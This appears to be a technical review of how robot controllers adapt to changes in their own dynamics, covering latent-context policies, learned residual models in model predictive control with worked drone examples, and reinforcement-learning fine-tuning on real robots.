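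The policy flew ten real drones weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg. On one small drone, its error in tracking a figure eight was 0.19 m, compared with 0.17 m for a policy trained specifically for that drone. However, some drones slowly bobbed up and down. The policy relies heavily on velocity readings to infer a drone's properties, and delaying those readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds in simulation reproduced the bobbing. A policy that identifies its own body from sensor data can therefore respond to a sensing fault as if its body had changed.

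### Is it learning, or a policy with a memory?

Eschmann and colleagues and Liu and colleagues call this in-context learning, a term from language models for improvement that comes from recent input while the weights stay fixed. Nguyen and colleagues disagree because, like Niu and colleagues, they count only lasting changes as learning. For example, they describe SplitAdapter as inference with a frozen policy, not continued learning. SplitAdapter helps a humanoid lift and carry objects by estimating the load separately from other errors in the robot's dynamics. With a 6 kg load, heavier than any in training, it succeeded in 93.3% of trials, compared with 60% for a version that combined both estimates in one vector.

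The biped that walks on its third attempt is the hardest case for their view, because its failures improve its later behaviour. But the improvement lasts only as long as the policy's memory, which covers about 18 seconds in LocoFormer and resets in RAPTOR whenever someone activates the policy. A robot with a worn joint would have to identify the fault again each time it lost that memory, and a year of experience would not make it any faster at doing so.

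The network can recognise only the kinds of variation covered in its training. Kumar and colleagues state that RMA depends on this coverage, and RAPTOR provides a clean test. It was trained on drones with thrust-to-weight ratios of up to 5. On a simulated drone with a ratio of 12, the policy stayed in control but made large errors in height. When the researchers capped the same drone's ratio at 5, it tracked its path very well.

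Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, argue that RMA makes this limit worse because engineers choose in advance which physical values the vector will encode. They instead train the encoder to give similar vectors to movements recorded under the same physics and different vectors to movements recorded under different physics. This training requires knowing which recordings share the same physics, but not the physical values themselves. They tested the method on four simulated bodies by disabling one motor mid-run, a fault that none of the policies had trained on. The table shows the average reward after the fault.

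| Simulated body | Randomization, no adaptation | RMA | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 182 | 394 | 596 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 739 | 292 | 952 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs, running) | 1,593 | 2,862 | 2,071 |
| Ant (four legs) | 1,533 | 72 | 1,003 |

The new method beat RMA on three of the four bodies. RMA did worse on two bodies than a policy that didn't adapt (first column), and the new method also did worse than that policy on the ant. A policy that acts on a wrong estimate can do worse than one that has no estimate.

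Xu and colleagues also argue that RMA struggles when conditions change within its window of history, because the window then contains conflicting evidence. Their results support this only weakly. On Walker2d, RMA's score fell only slightly, from 4,139 under constant conditions to 4,062 under changing ones. On the ant, it fell from 1,033 to 623, but it was already poor under constant conditions.

LocoFormer adapted to locked knees and shortened legs, though its training included neither. These cases may not be exceptions to the limit, because the training did include sudden disturbances and wide variation in body shape, joint limits and motor response. The policy may have handled a damaged robot the way it handles other unusual bodies. If so, the result suggests widening the training range, but doesn't show that a frozen policy can handle any kind of change.

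### Are separate teacher and student phases still needed?

RMA's first phase trains a teacher with privileged information, and its second trains a student that has to manage without it. The teacher can come to depend on details that no history of movement reveals. Fu, Cheng and Pathak (2022), in *Deep Whole-Body Control*, call this the realizability gap. They closed it on a quadruped with an arm by training both parts at once, with a single loss:

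L = −J + λ‖z − ẑ‖ + ‖ẑ − z‖

J is the expected return, z is the encoder's vector and ẑ is the module's estimate of it. The last two terms look identical, but the λ term adjusts only the encoder, moving z towards something the module can estimate, while the final term adjusts only the module. RMA corresponds to setting λ to zero and training the module afterwards.

In simulation, this reduced the average distance between z and ẑ from 0.31 to 0.0002. Survival rose from 95.2% with RMA to 97.4%, and the arm's position error fell from 0.26 to 0.21. A robust policy survived 95.8% of the time, but mostly by standing still.

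*CTS* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) also merged the two training phases. Its teacher and student share one policy network, and both improve through reinforcement learning, so the student does more than copy the teacher. This reduced the error in following speed commands by up to 20% compared with two-phase training.

A third design removes the teacher and gives privileged information only to the critic, which engineers can discard after training. *PALo* (2025) uses this design, arguing that two-phase training uses data inefficiently and that students often perform worse than their teachers. However, *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) warns that if the critic has far more information than the actor, the actor can struggle to learn complex behaviour from reward alone. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) keeps the teacher but restricts it to quantities that the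 student can infer, except for a foot-contact signal that helps on stepping stones and narrow beams.

The choice between imitating a privileged teacher and using reinforcement learning directly may depend on how predictable the robot's motion is. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on simulated walking and running tasks. Without random noise in the motors, a student that practised while the teacher corrected it did best on all three tasks and trained faster. As the researchers added noise, direct reinforcement learning overtook it. Noise makes the student less certain of the robot's true state, but the teacher demonstrates actions that suit an agent with no uncertainty. Students did better when they copied a teacher trained with more noise than they would face themselves.

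Imitation also doesn't encourage actions whose only purpose is to gather information, another weakness that Song and colleagues note from earlier work. A teacher that receives the exact friction gains nothing by testing the ice with one foot before stepping on it, so a student that copies the teacher never learns to test it. LocoFormer's training can reward such a test because a better later attempt adds to the total reward.

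Training therefore no longer needs separate phases. LocoFormer learned from reward without a teacher, using a single network that takes the history directly as input. This design had failed in the original RMA experiments. LocoFormer needed about 500 times as much computation as a policy for one robot, but this is a small amount per body because it trained on 100,000 generated bodies. For a laboratory with a single quadruped, RMA is still more practical because it trains in 27 hours on a desktop computer.

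## How does a controller learn the errors in its own model while it runs?

A latent context lets a frozen policy respond to the kinds of change its training covered. A controller that plans with an explicit model has a more direct signal, the difference between predicted and measured motion. It can also learn to predict that difference.

### A known model plus a learned correction

In model predictive control (MPC), the model is often a set of equations that engineers write down in advance from the robot's mass, dimensions and motor strength. If the robot then picks up a load, the equations are wrong. The controller can compensate with a residual model, a learned correction added to the known one:

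xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ) + r(xₖ, uₖ)

Here x is the robot's state (for example, its position, speed and tilt), u is the command, f is the engineers' model and r is the residual model. *T2S-MPC* (Shen, Wang and Shi, 2026) uses this form for a simulated drone and also lets r vary with time.

After each command, the controller subtracts the prediction of its existing model, f, from the measured state. It uses the difference as one training example for r, a learned correction to f. It then updates r and plans the next command with f + r. Because f already covers most of the physics, r only has to correct for the small part that f misses.

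### A drone picks up 200 grams

Suppose a drone's model gives its mass as 1.0 kg, and the drone picks up a 0.2 kg parcel. To hover, the controller commands 9.81 N of thrust, which would exactly balance the weight of a 1.0 kg drone. The model predicts no acceleration. The real drone weighs 1.2 kg and accelerates downward at

9.81 − 9.81/1.2 = 1.635 m/s²

The simplest residual is a constant, r = −1.635. With this correction, the model gives a hovering thrust of 9.81 + 1.635 = 11.445 N. The drone still accelerates downward at 0.2725 m/s², because part of the added thrust goes into lifting the parcel. A second correction raises the thrust to 11.718 N and reduces the downward acceleration to 0.045 m/s², since each correction divides the error by six.

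A residual proportional to thrust, r = c·u, does better. The first measurement gives c = −1.635/9.81 = −1/6. After this one sample, the corrected model predicts hover at 11.772 N, the correct thrust for a 1.2 kg drone.

The constant also causes errors in plans that include a fast climb. Even after it has settled at the right value for hovering, the model predicts that 15 N of thrust will accelerate the drone upward at 3.23 m/s², when the true acceleration is 2.69 m/s².

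The proportional form is better only because the cause was extra mass. A steady downdraught of 1.635 N on the original 1.0 kg drone would produce the same first measurement. In that case, the constant residual would give the right thrust at once, and the proportional residual would overshoot by 0.327 N. The controller cannot distinguish a parcel from a downdraught with one sample, so the engineer's choice of form determines which one it assumes until the drone has flown at more than one thrust.

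Form matters even more when a robot touches things. Huang, Aydinoglu and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Contact-Implicit Model Predictive Control with Online Residual Learning*, had a robot arm roll fruit along a path on a table, starting from a model in which the fruit was a rigid sphere. Contact switches on and off abruptly, so a smooth correction to the equation of motion fits it poorly. They put the residual in the contact condition instead:

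0 ≤ λ ⊥ (gap + r) ≥ 0

The symbol ⊥ means that the contact force λ, the corrected gap, or both must be zero. The full condition also includes sliding and friction. Changing r changes when the model predicts contact. The arm's controller updated r about 20 times a second, and the arm handled real oranges and limes, whose surfaces are not smooth spheres.

### Fitting the correction

Recursive least squares is the cheapest way to fit r when engineers can choose its ingredients, called features. The residual is a weighted sum of features, r = w·φ(x, u), and each new sample adjusts the weights:

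w ← w + k(measured residual − w·φ)

k = Pφ / (σ² + φᵀPφ)

P describes the uncertainty in the weights, and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise. At first P is large, so one sample changes the weights a lot. As samples accumulate, P shrinks and each new sample changes them less. In the drone example, the thrust is the only feature, and the first sample moves its weight from 0 almost to −1/6.

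*Online Learning of Heterogeneous Locomotion Dynamics under Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a legged robot that carries an arm. A frozen policy controls the legs, and the planner sends it speed commands. In the known model, the body follows these commands exactly, and the learned residual corrects the model to match how the body actually responds. The right features for the residual are unknown, so the method uses 64 cosines of the state and command with random frequencies. A weighted sum of enough such cosines can approximate any smooth function. Planning and learning both run 50 times a second.

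A Gaussian process estimates the model's error in a new situation from stored samples of similar ones, without needing a list of features. It also gives each estimate a variance, which grows as the situation becomes less like the stored samples. Its computing time rises steeply with the number of samples. In *L4acados*, Lahr, Näf and colleagues (2024) built fast software for this purpose and tested it on a simulated miniature racing car. A control step took 6 milliseconds without a correction, 12 with a fixed set of 400 samples, and 17 with 100 samples that the controller kept replacing as it drove. The researchers put the practical limit for such online updating at roughly 100 samples.

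Small neural networks can represent more complicated errors, but they learn slowly because they need repeated gradient steps. Shen and colleagues update the last layer every 0.2 seconds to follow quick changes, and the earlier layers every 0.5 seconds to keep the learned features stable. Each update took about 1 second on a laptop, which is acceptable in a simulator that can be paused but too slow for a falling drone.

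Their network also receives the time, encoded as sine and cosine waves. Under a drifting sideways disturbance, the drone's average position error was 2.6 cm without learning, 2.2 cm with an ordinary online network, and 1.5 cm with the full method. The full method's advantage was larger under some periodic disturbances, but their periods of 2 and 4 seconds match two of the waves supplied to the network, so these tests suit the method unusually well. The ordinary network did slightly worse than no learning in four of six periodic tests.

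### Preparing the network before deployment

Learning is slow largely because the network starts out knowing nothing useful. Meta-learning first trains it on many related systems, so that it can adapt to a new one with only a little data.

Mei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Online Adaptive Neural MPC via Meta-Learning*, apply a standard method called MAML to the residual network. They simulate many versions of a robot with different physical properties. For each version, the method takes a trial gradient step from shared starting weights θ on one small set of samples:

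θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ)

It then measures the error of θ′ on a second set from the same robot and adjusts θ to reduce that error. The starting weights need not be good for any one robot, as long as they become good after a step or so.

Mei and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart that balances a pole, with the model's masses and pole length set to 66% of their true values. MPC without a residual failed in all 100 trials. A residual network with random starting weights succeeded in 98, and the meta-learned one in all 100. Meta-learning had a clearer effect on speed, cutting the average time to steady the pole from 3.7 to 2.6 seconds. On a simulated drone, the meta-learned network also settled faster and with less oscillation, although the drone's true mass lay within the range used in meta-training. Each update used only 20 samples, but the computer could run only two updates a second.

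Nagabandi and colleagues had earlier applied the same idea to a complete dynamics model, instead of a correction, in their 2018 method GrBAL (gradient-based adaptive learner). Meta-training chooses starting weights so that a gradient step on the last few moments of movement improves predictions of the next few. During deployment, the controller takes that step from the same starting weights each time and plans with the updated model. Errors from earlier updates therefore don't accumulate, but the controller also loses anything it learned more than a few moments ago.

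A controller needs less computation while it runs if the features are learned beforehand and it adapts only their weights. The online problem is then least squares again. The best-known early example on drones is Neural-Fly, which O'Connell and colleagues published in 2022 for flight in strong wind. They trained a network to learn features that were useful across different winds, and in flight the controller adjusted only the linear coefficients that combine them.

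Yadav, Ujjawal and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Coupled and Regime-Dependent Dynamics for Aerial Manipulation*, use a similar division on a real 2.2 kg drone with a two-jointed arm. They recorded five minutes of flight with each of three payloads (0, 200 and 400 g) and trained a network to compress the last 0.15 seconds of movement into 16 features. In flight, the network stays frozen and least squares updates the 16 weights for each part of the state. Feature extraction and the update together take 1.7 milliseconds on a powerful laptop connected to the drone by Wi-Fi.

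The table compares the methods. The computers differ, so the times are only a rough guide.

| Estimator | Data | Computing | Reports uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on 64 random features (Zhang and colleagues) | One sample per update, no earlier data | 50 updates a second | Yes |
| Gaussian process (Lahr and colleagues) | Up to about 100 stored samples | 17 ms per control step, including planning | Yes |
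| Neural network, two speeds (Shen and colleagues) | Batches of samples, no earlier data | About 1 s per update | No |
| Neural network, meta-learned start (Mei and colleagues) | 20 samples per update, after training on many simulated robots | About 0.5 s per update | No |
| Pretrained features, online last layer (Yadav and colleagues) | One sample per update, after 15 minutes of flight | 1.7 ms per update | Yes |

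Least squares on good features is the most practical choice for a robot that has to correct itself within a second. The neural networks could represent more unusual errors, but in these tests they updated too slowly for this to help.

### Should the controller learn from a shove?

A large prediction error may mean the robot has picked up a load, in which case the controller should learn from the error quickly. It may also mean somebody has bumped into the robot, and a correction learned from the bump will be wrong a second later.

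Zhang and colleagues designed their estimator to ignore bumps. It treats each error as coming from either ordinary operation or an unusual event, with a much wider spread for errors from unusual events. An error far outside the ordinary range probably came from an unusual event, so the estimator shrinks the update towards zero. While the residual model is still uncertain, large errors are likely even in ordinary operation, so the estimator discounts them less.

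In simulation, a 100 N force pushed the robot in three directions in turn, and the error at the tip of the arm returned to 0.01 m after each push. A comparison method that learned from every sample equally did not quickly recover its earlier accuracy. On the real robot, shoves by hand moved the tip 0.40 to 0.54 m off target, and it came back each time. When the robot pushed open a 15 kg door, the controller did add the steady resistance to its model. The error rose to 0.08 m at first contact and fell to about 0.01 m by the time the door was open.

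Yadav and colleagues address the opposite problem, that P is small after minutes of steady flight, so the estimator reacts slowly when the drone drops its payload. When errors exceed their expected size in several parts of the state at once, their method enlarges P so that the next few samples change the weights more. In ten trials with a 500 g payload, it detected every release, typically within 60 milliseconds. With 200 g, it detected six of ten and took 140 milliseconds. It also raised false alarms before the release in up to two of ten trials.

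These remedies conflict. Zhang and colleagues' update fades as the error grows, and their P never increases again, so their estimator could treat a sudden heavy load as a very long shove. The door example shows that the estimator still responds to a moderate lasting force, but it isn't the hardest case. Yadav and colleagues' monitor could react to a shove as if the drone had changed, although it limits the influence of extreme samples. An error's size alone isn't enough to determine the right response. Its duration is better evidence, but waiting to observe it delays the correction.

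### Planning with a correction that may be wrong

A planner searches for the commands with the best predicted outcome, so if the residual model wrongly predicts that an unfamiliar manoeuvre will work very well, the planner will tend to choose it. The uncertainty estimate can prevent this in two ways.

One is to tighten the constraints. Lahr and colleagues propagate the uncertainty through the plan, so that it usually grows with each predicted step, and keep the car further from the edge of the track where the prediction is less certain. A limit h(x, u) ≤ 0 becomes

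h(x, u) + γ√(CΣCᵀ) ≤ 0

Σ is the predicted uncertainty in the state, C measures how strongly the limit depends on the state, and γ sets the required confidence (about 1.64 for 95%). If the car must stay within 20 cm of the centreline and its predicted position has a standard deviation of 5 cm, the planner must keep the predicted position within 20 − 1.64 × 5 = 11.8 cm of the centreline.

The table shows what this did for the simulated racing car, whose uncorrected model overestimated the tyres' grip.

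| Model used by the planner | Laps in 100 seconds | Crossed the track limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model | 20.3 | No |
| Uncorrected model | 20.4 | Yes |
| Gaussian process, no data yet | 15.7 | No |
| Gaussian process, learning online from up to 100 samples | 17.2 | No |
| Gaussian process, 400 samples recorded earlier | 19.4 | No |

With no data, the car stayed near the centreline because almost everything was uncertain. As it collected samples, the margins shrank and it drove faster. A real miniature car showed the same change between its first and sixth laps. This is attractive because the robot starts cautious and becomes less so only where it has data.

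Zhang and colleagues instead scale down the correction itself. They multiply it by

η = max(0, 1 − uncertainty / size of the correction)

If the drone's correction of 1.635 m/s² had an uncertainty of 0.5 m/s², the planner would apply 69% of it. If the uncertainty were larger than the correction, the planner would use the engineers' model without the correction. When a shove seems likely, the planner also stops using predictions of the body's motion and moves the arm towards a safe posture while the walking policy restores the robot's balance.

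The simulations covered two arms at three mounting positions. The arm's tip followed its path with an error of 0.04 to 0.10 m without learning, 0.04 to 0.06 m with the comparison method and 0.01 to 0.02 m with the proposed method. On the real robot, the error began at about 0.10 m and averaged 0.02 m after roughly the first 7 seconds. The real robot ran only the proposed method, so its advantage over the alternatives was measured only in simulation.

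Yadav and colleagues' planner does not use uncertainty. It applies the best estimate in full for the first four of its 20 predicted steps, then fades it out because errors accumulate over longer predictions. Even so, their method had the lowest tracking error of the six they flew, including with a 500 g payload, which was heavier than any in training. After the drone released its load, tracking recovered less well with the uncorrected model and with the residuals fitted beforehand.

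### When learning is worse than not learning

Like the world models that Mete and colleagues adapted, a residual model learns only from what the robot does, but the planner may need predictions for situations the robot has not experienced. *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Residual Dynamics for Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (Aoki, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how this limitation affected a simulated off-road vehicle that had to reach a goal within 10 seconds. The study tested each method in 135 runs on terrain that had not been used for tuning.

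| Controller | Success, frequent updates | Success, infrequent updates |
|---|---|---|
| No residual | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Residual learned from whatever the vehicle meets | 72.6% | 68.1% |
| Residual, with a preference for uncertain situations | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Residual, with a preference for information useful to the task | 91.9% | 95.6% |
| Residual known exactly | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary online learning made the vehicle less reliable than not updating the model at all. Aoki and colleagues suggest that the residual was inaccurate on parts of the route that the data covered poorly, and that a bad correction there was worse than none. Seeking out uncertain situations for their own sake didn't help either.

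Their method scores each candidate plan by how much a measurement early in the plan would reduce the uncertainty later in the same plan. For a Gaussian process, this reduction has a simple formula:

reduction = Σ(q, p)² / (Σ(p, p) + σ²)

Σ(q, p) is the covariance between the model's errors at the early point p and the later point q, and σ² is again the noise. The reduction is large when the two points are similar, and the controller can compute it before taking the measurement. The method then gives more weight to plans that already look good for reaching the goal. Without that weighting, the success rate fell to 77.0% with frequent updates and 67.4% with infrequent ones.

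All the learning controllers in this test applied the estimated correction at full strength. Scaling it down where the estimate was uncertain might have prevented some of the harm, but Aoki and colleagues didn't try this. The vehicle's behaviour also changed sharply between types of ground in their simulation, which makes old data less useful. Still, the result is evidence that a controller can perform worse when it corrects its model while running.

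### The case for fitting the residual beforehand

Some engineers prefer to learn the residual from recorded flights and then leave it fixed. *MPC with Learned Residual Dynamics with Application on Omnidirectional MAVs* (Brunner, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does this for a drone whose tilting rotors let it hover at any angle. Brunner and colleagues point out that an online estimator has to observe a disturbance before it can correct it, and that this delay can impair flight. A model learned beforehand can supply the correction when the drone needs it.

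The argument is sound for the errors Brunner and colleagues considered, such as airflow between neighbouring rotors, slightly misaligned parts and differences between propellers, which come from the drone itself and recur on every flight. They explicitly assume that no other disturbance changes over time, which rules out a new parcel or a gust of wind. The delay is also worst for an estimator that outputs only the current disturbing force. A residual that depends on the state and the command, like the proportional one in the drone example, can predict the error of a manoeuvre before the drone attempts it.

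Lahr and colleagues also fitted their correction between runs, using a full-size car. They recorded one double lane change at 30 km/h, fitted a Gaussian process to 136 samples from it, and repeated the manoeuvre with the correction fixed. The car followed its path more accurately and steered more gently. For errors that stay the same, fitting between runs gives most of the benefit of learning during a run, and engineers can examine the correction before anyone drives with it.

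### What the guarantees assume

Zhang and colleagues prove that the error of their residual model shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. The proof assumes that the 64 random features can represent the true residual exactly, that this residual does not change, and that the weights remain bounded. It also requires persistent excitation, meaning that the data keeps covering every combination of features that matters. A drone in a steady hover violates this condition because its thrust stays the same, and more of the same data cannot distinguish the effect of a parcel from that of a downdraught. Weights that the data does not determine can also drift without any visible effect until the robot does something new.

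A second result is that the scaled correction never makes a prediction worse than the engineers' model alone, provided the uncertainty estimate is large enough to cover the true error. Aoki and colleagues' vehicle lacked this guarantee. The margin required by the proof depends on constants that nobody knows for a real robot, so in practice engineers set the margin by hand.

The tightened constraints are meant to keep the car within each limit with a set probability, such as 95%. This probability is approximate because Lahr and colleagues derive it by treating the car's uncertain state as normally distributed and the dynamics as nearly linear around the plan. It also applies to one limit at one moment, so the chance of staying within every limit for a whole lap is lower.

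None of this shows that the robot as a whole stays stable while it learns. Yadav and colleagues say they do not guarantee the stability of their controller, or even that the planner will always find a plan that respects its limits. Zhang and colleagues leave the stability of the combined learner, planner and walking policy to future work.

Even with perfect measurements, the drone's controller can fail to find the right thrust. Suppose the drone's modelled mass of 1.0 kg includes a 0.6 kg parcel, and the drone drops it. At 9.81 N of thrust, the remaining 0.4 kg accelerates upward at 14.7 m/s². To cancel a constant residual of that size, the controller would need negative thrust, so it switches the motors off. The drone then falls at 9.81 m/s², as the model predicts, so the measured residual is zero and the controller returns to 9.81 N. It keeps alternating between the two. Applying only 40%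 of each correction would stop the alternation, but it would also slow the response to the added 0.2 kg parcel, because each round would remove a third of the error instead of five-sixths. With a residual proportional to thrust, the controller would find the right value, 3.924 N, after one sample.

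## What does reinforcement learning on the deployed robot add to simulation training?

A walking policy trained by reinforcement learning can adapt without an explicit model to correct, by resuming its training on the real robot, if the robot can compute its own reward. This takes far longer than inferring a latent context, and the robot falls over while it learns, but the policy can learn behaviour that its training in simulation did not require.

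### Practising on a lawn

Smith, Kew and colleagues (2021), in *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning*, built a complete system of this kind for a small quadruped, the Unitree A1. In simulation, they trained a separate policy for each skill by rewarding the robot for following a reference motion. The pacing gait, for example, came from motion-capture recordings of a dog. Half of the reward depends on the joint angles:

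pose reward = exp(−5 Σ (target angle − actual angle)²)

The joint-matching part of the reward equals 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the errors grow. The robot can compute it anywhere because it measures its own joints. The rest of the reward includes the body's speed, which no sensor on the robot measures directly. The system estimates speed from acceleration and corrects the estimate whenever a foot touches the ground. For that correction, it assumes the foot is stationary and works out the body's speed from the leg's motion. A slipping foot breaks this assumption, but the estimate was still good enough for learning on slippery grass.

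On the real robot, training continues with the same algorithm, but the replay buffer starts empty. This buffer stores past experience for the algorithm to train on, and the simulated experience describes the wrong physics. The pretrained policy first runs for 5,000 control steps, about two and a half minutes, to refill the buffer. The robot then repeats a cycle:

1. It attempts the skill, and the system records the states, actions and rewards.
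2. A recovery policy returns the robot to a standing position.
3. The algorithm updates the critics and the policy on data from the buffer.
4. The robot tries again with the updated policy.

Smith and colleagues trained the recovery policy in simulation by dropping the robot from about half a metre at random angles. The policy worked every time in the real experiments, even on memory foam. To keep the robot on the lawn, the system paced forward or backward, whichever would bring the robot closer to its starting point. A person still had to reposition it occasionally, and practising for longer without such help is a separate research problem.

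Before fine-tuning, the forward gait hardly moved the robot across the grass, and the backward gait tended to trip it. After less than two hours of fine-tuning, the robot paced steadily in both directions with very few failures. The researchers also trained a side-stepping motion on carpet, a doormat with crevices and a 4 cm memory-foam mattress. On all three surfaces, the pretrained policy made the robot twitch violently and fall. After less than 2.5 hours of training on each, it side-stepped without stumbling. These times include battery changes and dealing with malfunctions.

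### Why repeated updates inflate the critic's estimates

A robot running at 33 control steps a second collects fewer than 240,000 steps in two uninterrupted hours, whereas RMA's policy trained on 1.2 billion simulated steps. Training on a real robot therefore has to get more out of each step, usually by making several gradient updates for every step of new data. These repeated updates can make the critic greatly overestimate future rewards.

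The critic learns to match a target that contains its own estimate of the future:

y = r + γQ(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, a′ is the action the policy would take there, and Q is the critic's estimate. The policy favours actions with high estimates, so it tends to pick those the critic overrates.

Suppose two actions are each worth exactly 10, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 9 or 11. The higher estimate is 11 three times out of four, so the best available action appears to be worth 10.5 on average. The extra 0.5 enters the target for the previous situation, and that situation's inflated value enters the target for the one before it. If every step added the same error and the discount factor γ were 0.99, the accumulated error could approach 50, five times the true value. New experience would reveal the error, but many updates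 on the same old data let it grow before the robot has tried the overrated action.

Smith and colleagues limited this with an algorithm called REDQ, which trains ten critics. For each target, it draws two of them at random and uses the lower estimate:

y = r + γ min(Qᵢ(s′, a′), Qⱼ(s′, a′))

In the example, using the lower of two independent estimates for each action reduces the chosen action's average estimate from 10.5 to 9.875. A slight underestimate is usually less harmful than an overestimate, because the policy doesn't learn to favor actions whose values are underestimated. Using the lowest of all ten estimates would give an average of almost exactly 9, which is too pessimistic. In simulation, REDQ learned better than the same method with a standard critic.

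### Fine-tuning compared with RMA

Smith and colleagues also compared fine-tuning against RMA and latent search, which tries different latent vectors and keeps those that yield more reward. They trained all the policies in simulation on flat ground, varying mass, motor strength, friction and delay. They then moved the policies to three simulated terrains, each in ten versions with different physical properties.

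Both RMA and latent search did well on flat ground similar to the training conditions. Their performance dropped sharply on rugged ground and on an icy surface with far less friction than any in training. RMA could not improve with more data because its weights were fixed, and its module had never learned to recognise such conditions. Latent search adapted, but only by choosing among behaviours the policy already had, none of which suited the new ground well. The fine-tuned policy also failed at first, but kept improving and eventually succeeded on all three terrains.

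The comparison deliberately puts RMA at a disadvantage. Kumar and colleagues trained the original version with friction as low as 0.05 and with varied ground height, which would have partly prepared it for both difficult terrains. The result therefore supports fine-tuning for conditions that engineers did not anticipate, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning is better than RMA for crossing ice.

The simulated comparison also leaves out the time and the falls that fine-tuning involves. RMA adapts in a fraction of a second, while fine-tuning takes minutes or hours, during which the robot falls repeatedly. A small quadruped can withstand many falls on grass, but a heavy humanoid might not withstand them on concrete. Fine-tuning is also worthwhile only if the conditions last long enough. Smith and colleagues fine-tuned separately on each surface, so a robot that moved between grass and carpet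 might need a different policy for each.

### Why performance drops when online learning starts

A pretrained policy often performs worse when online training begins, before it improves. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, studied this drop on simulated kitchen tasks. They pretrained agents with offline reinforcement learning, which uses only recorded data, and then trained them online without that data. With two standard methods, the success rate immediately fell to nearly zero and never recovered. With a third, it fell and recovered, but then struggled to exceed its pretrained level.

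The cause is nearly the opposite of the inflated value estimates that REDQ prevents. Many offline methods assign low values to actions missing from the recorded data, so that the policy won't exploit unsupported estimates. When the agent starts acting, it soon encounters such actions, and their low values enter the critic's targets. If an action with a true value of 10 is estimated at 2, the critic also starts to undervalue the situation that leads to it, then the one before that. Zhou and colleagues call this a downward spiral. By the time the estimates recover, the policy may have lost behaviour that worked.

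Keeping the old data in training prevents the worst of the drop, because the critic keeps training on the situations it learned from. But it takes a lot of computation and can slow later progress. In three environments, an untrained agent that started with the recorded data in its buffer learned faster than a pretrained agent that kept training on the same data.

Warm-up avoids this drawback. The frozen pretrained policy acts for 5,000 steps, and the critic then adjusts to the resulting data before the policy has drifted. Zhou and colleagues followed this with ordinary online learning, using ten critics and four updates per step, and the combination outperformed methods both with and without retained data. Smith and colleagues had earlier filled their empty buffer the same way, also using 5,000 steps.

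How conservative the critic's value estimates should be depends on the stage of training. A calibrated critic, whose pretraining keeps its values on a realistic scale, reduced the initial drop but did not prevent it. During online learning, an ensemble limits overestimation without continuing to lower the value of everything unfamiliar.

*Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) later found that the policy can also cause the drop. Many robot policies learn by behaviour cloning, which means imitating recorded actions. If the cloning continues after the recordings are gone, the policy imitates its own recent actions, which are few and similar. The study found that this quickly erases the variety learned in pretraining, so the critic no longer receives useful new experience. Its remedy is to freeze the imitation network and let the critic keep learning which of the network's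 proposed actions is best.

On a simulated cube-moving task, the final success rate was 85% when cloning stopped immediately and 40% when it continued. On a task in which a four-legged robot moves a ball, the rates were 71% and 19%. A warm-up of 25,000 steps prevented the immediate collapse, but continued cloning still performed much worse. Stopping cloning helped only when the network could represent several distinct ways to act in the same situation. With a simpler policy centred on a single action, performance collapsed whether or not cloning stopped.

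### A small correction on top of a frozen policy

Residual reinforcement learning also keeps the pretrained policy frozen. It trains a second, much smaller policy whose output is added to the first:

action = base action + correction

*Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (Ankile, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) ran a method called ResFiT on a wheeled humanoid with two five-fingered hands. The base policy plans a sequence of movements at a time, or 870 numbers, which is too many for reinforcement learning to search efficiently. ResFiT learns a correction to only the 29 numbers of the current step. Engineers can limit the size of this correction to keep the robot's behaviour close to the base policy while it explores.

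In tests by Ankile and colleagues, a base policy trained on about 1,000 demonstrations of picking up objects succeeded only 14% of the time with a small woolly ball. After 134 practice attempts, or about 15 minutes of robot movement, the success rate was 64%. On a harder task, passing a package from one hand to the other, the rate rose from 23% to 64% after 343 attempts and about 76 minutes of movement. The researchers compared the policies from identical starting positions, without telling the evaluator which policy was running. These controls matter because lighting and the way a person places objects can change during a day of tests.

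The only reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. A person marked the outcomes and reset the scene after each attempt, so the total working time was longer than the minutes the robot spent moving. The correction also can't discover a fundamentally different strategy, since the base policy still determines most of the robot's behavior. This limit has a benefit, because policies trained without a base converged on faster, more aggressive movements that the researchers considered unsuitable for a real robot.

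### Learning from a person's corrections

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, in which a person watches a robot arm practise and takes over with a hand-held controller when it gets stuck. This help lets the robot explore beyond what a weak policy would find. The policy uses a pretrained vision network and 20 to 30 demonstrations but no simulated training, so learning on the robot replaces simulation here instead of refining its result.

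The system stores the person's corrections with both the demonstrations and the robot's own experience, and draws half of each training batch from each set. A separate network supplies the reward by classifying, from the camera images, whether an attempt has succeeded. The policy can depart from the corrections and find a quicker movement than the person used, because reinforcement learning favours earlier success.

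Most tasks, including inserting a memory card and assembling furniture, took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, but fitting a flexible timing belt took 6 hours. The trained policies succeeded in all 100 test trials on each task, compared with an average of 49.7% for imitation learning. On most tasks, both methods received a similar number of corrections. The average time to complete a task fell from 9.6 to 5.4 seconds. The share of practice time under human control fell to zero, so the final policy no longer depended on the person.

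Corrections mattered most on precise tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the robot succeeded 48% of the time at inserting the memory card and 0% at fitting a car dashboard, but 100% at flipping an object in a pan. Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because this makes the critic overestimate values. A plausible reason is that the critic learns to assign high values to states from which only the person could have succeeded.

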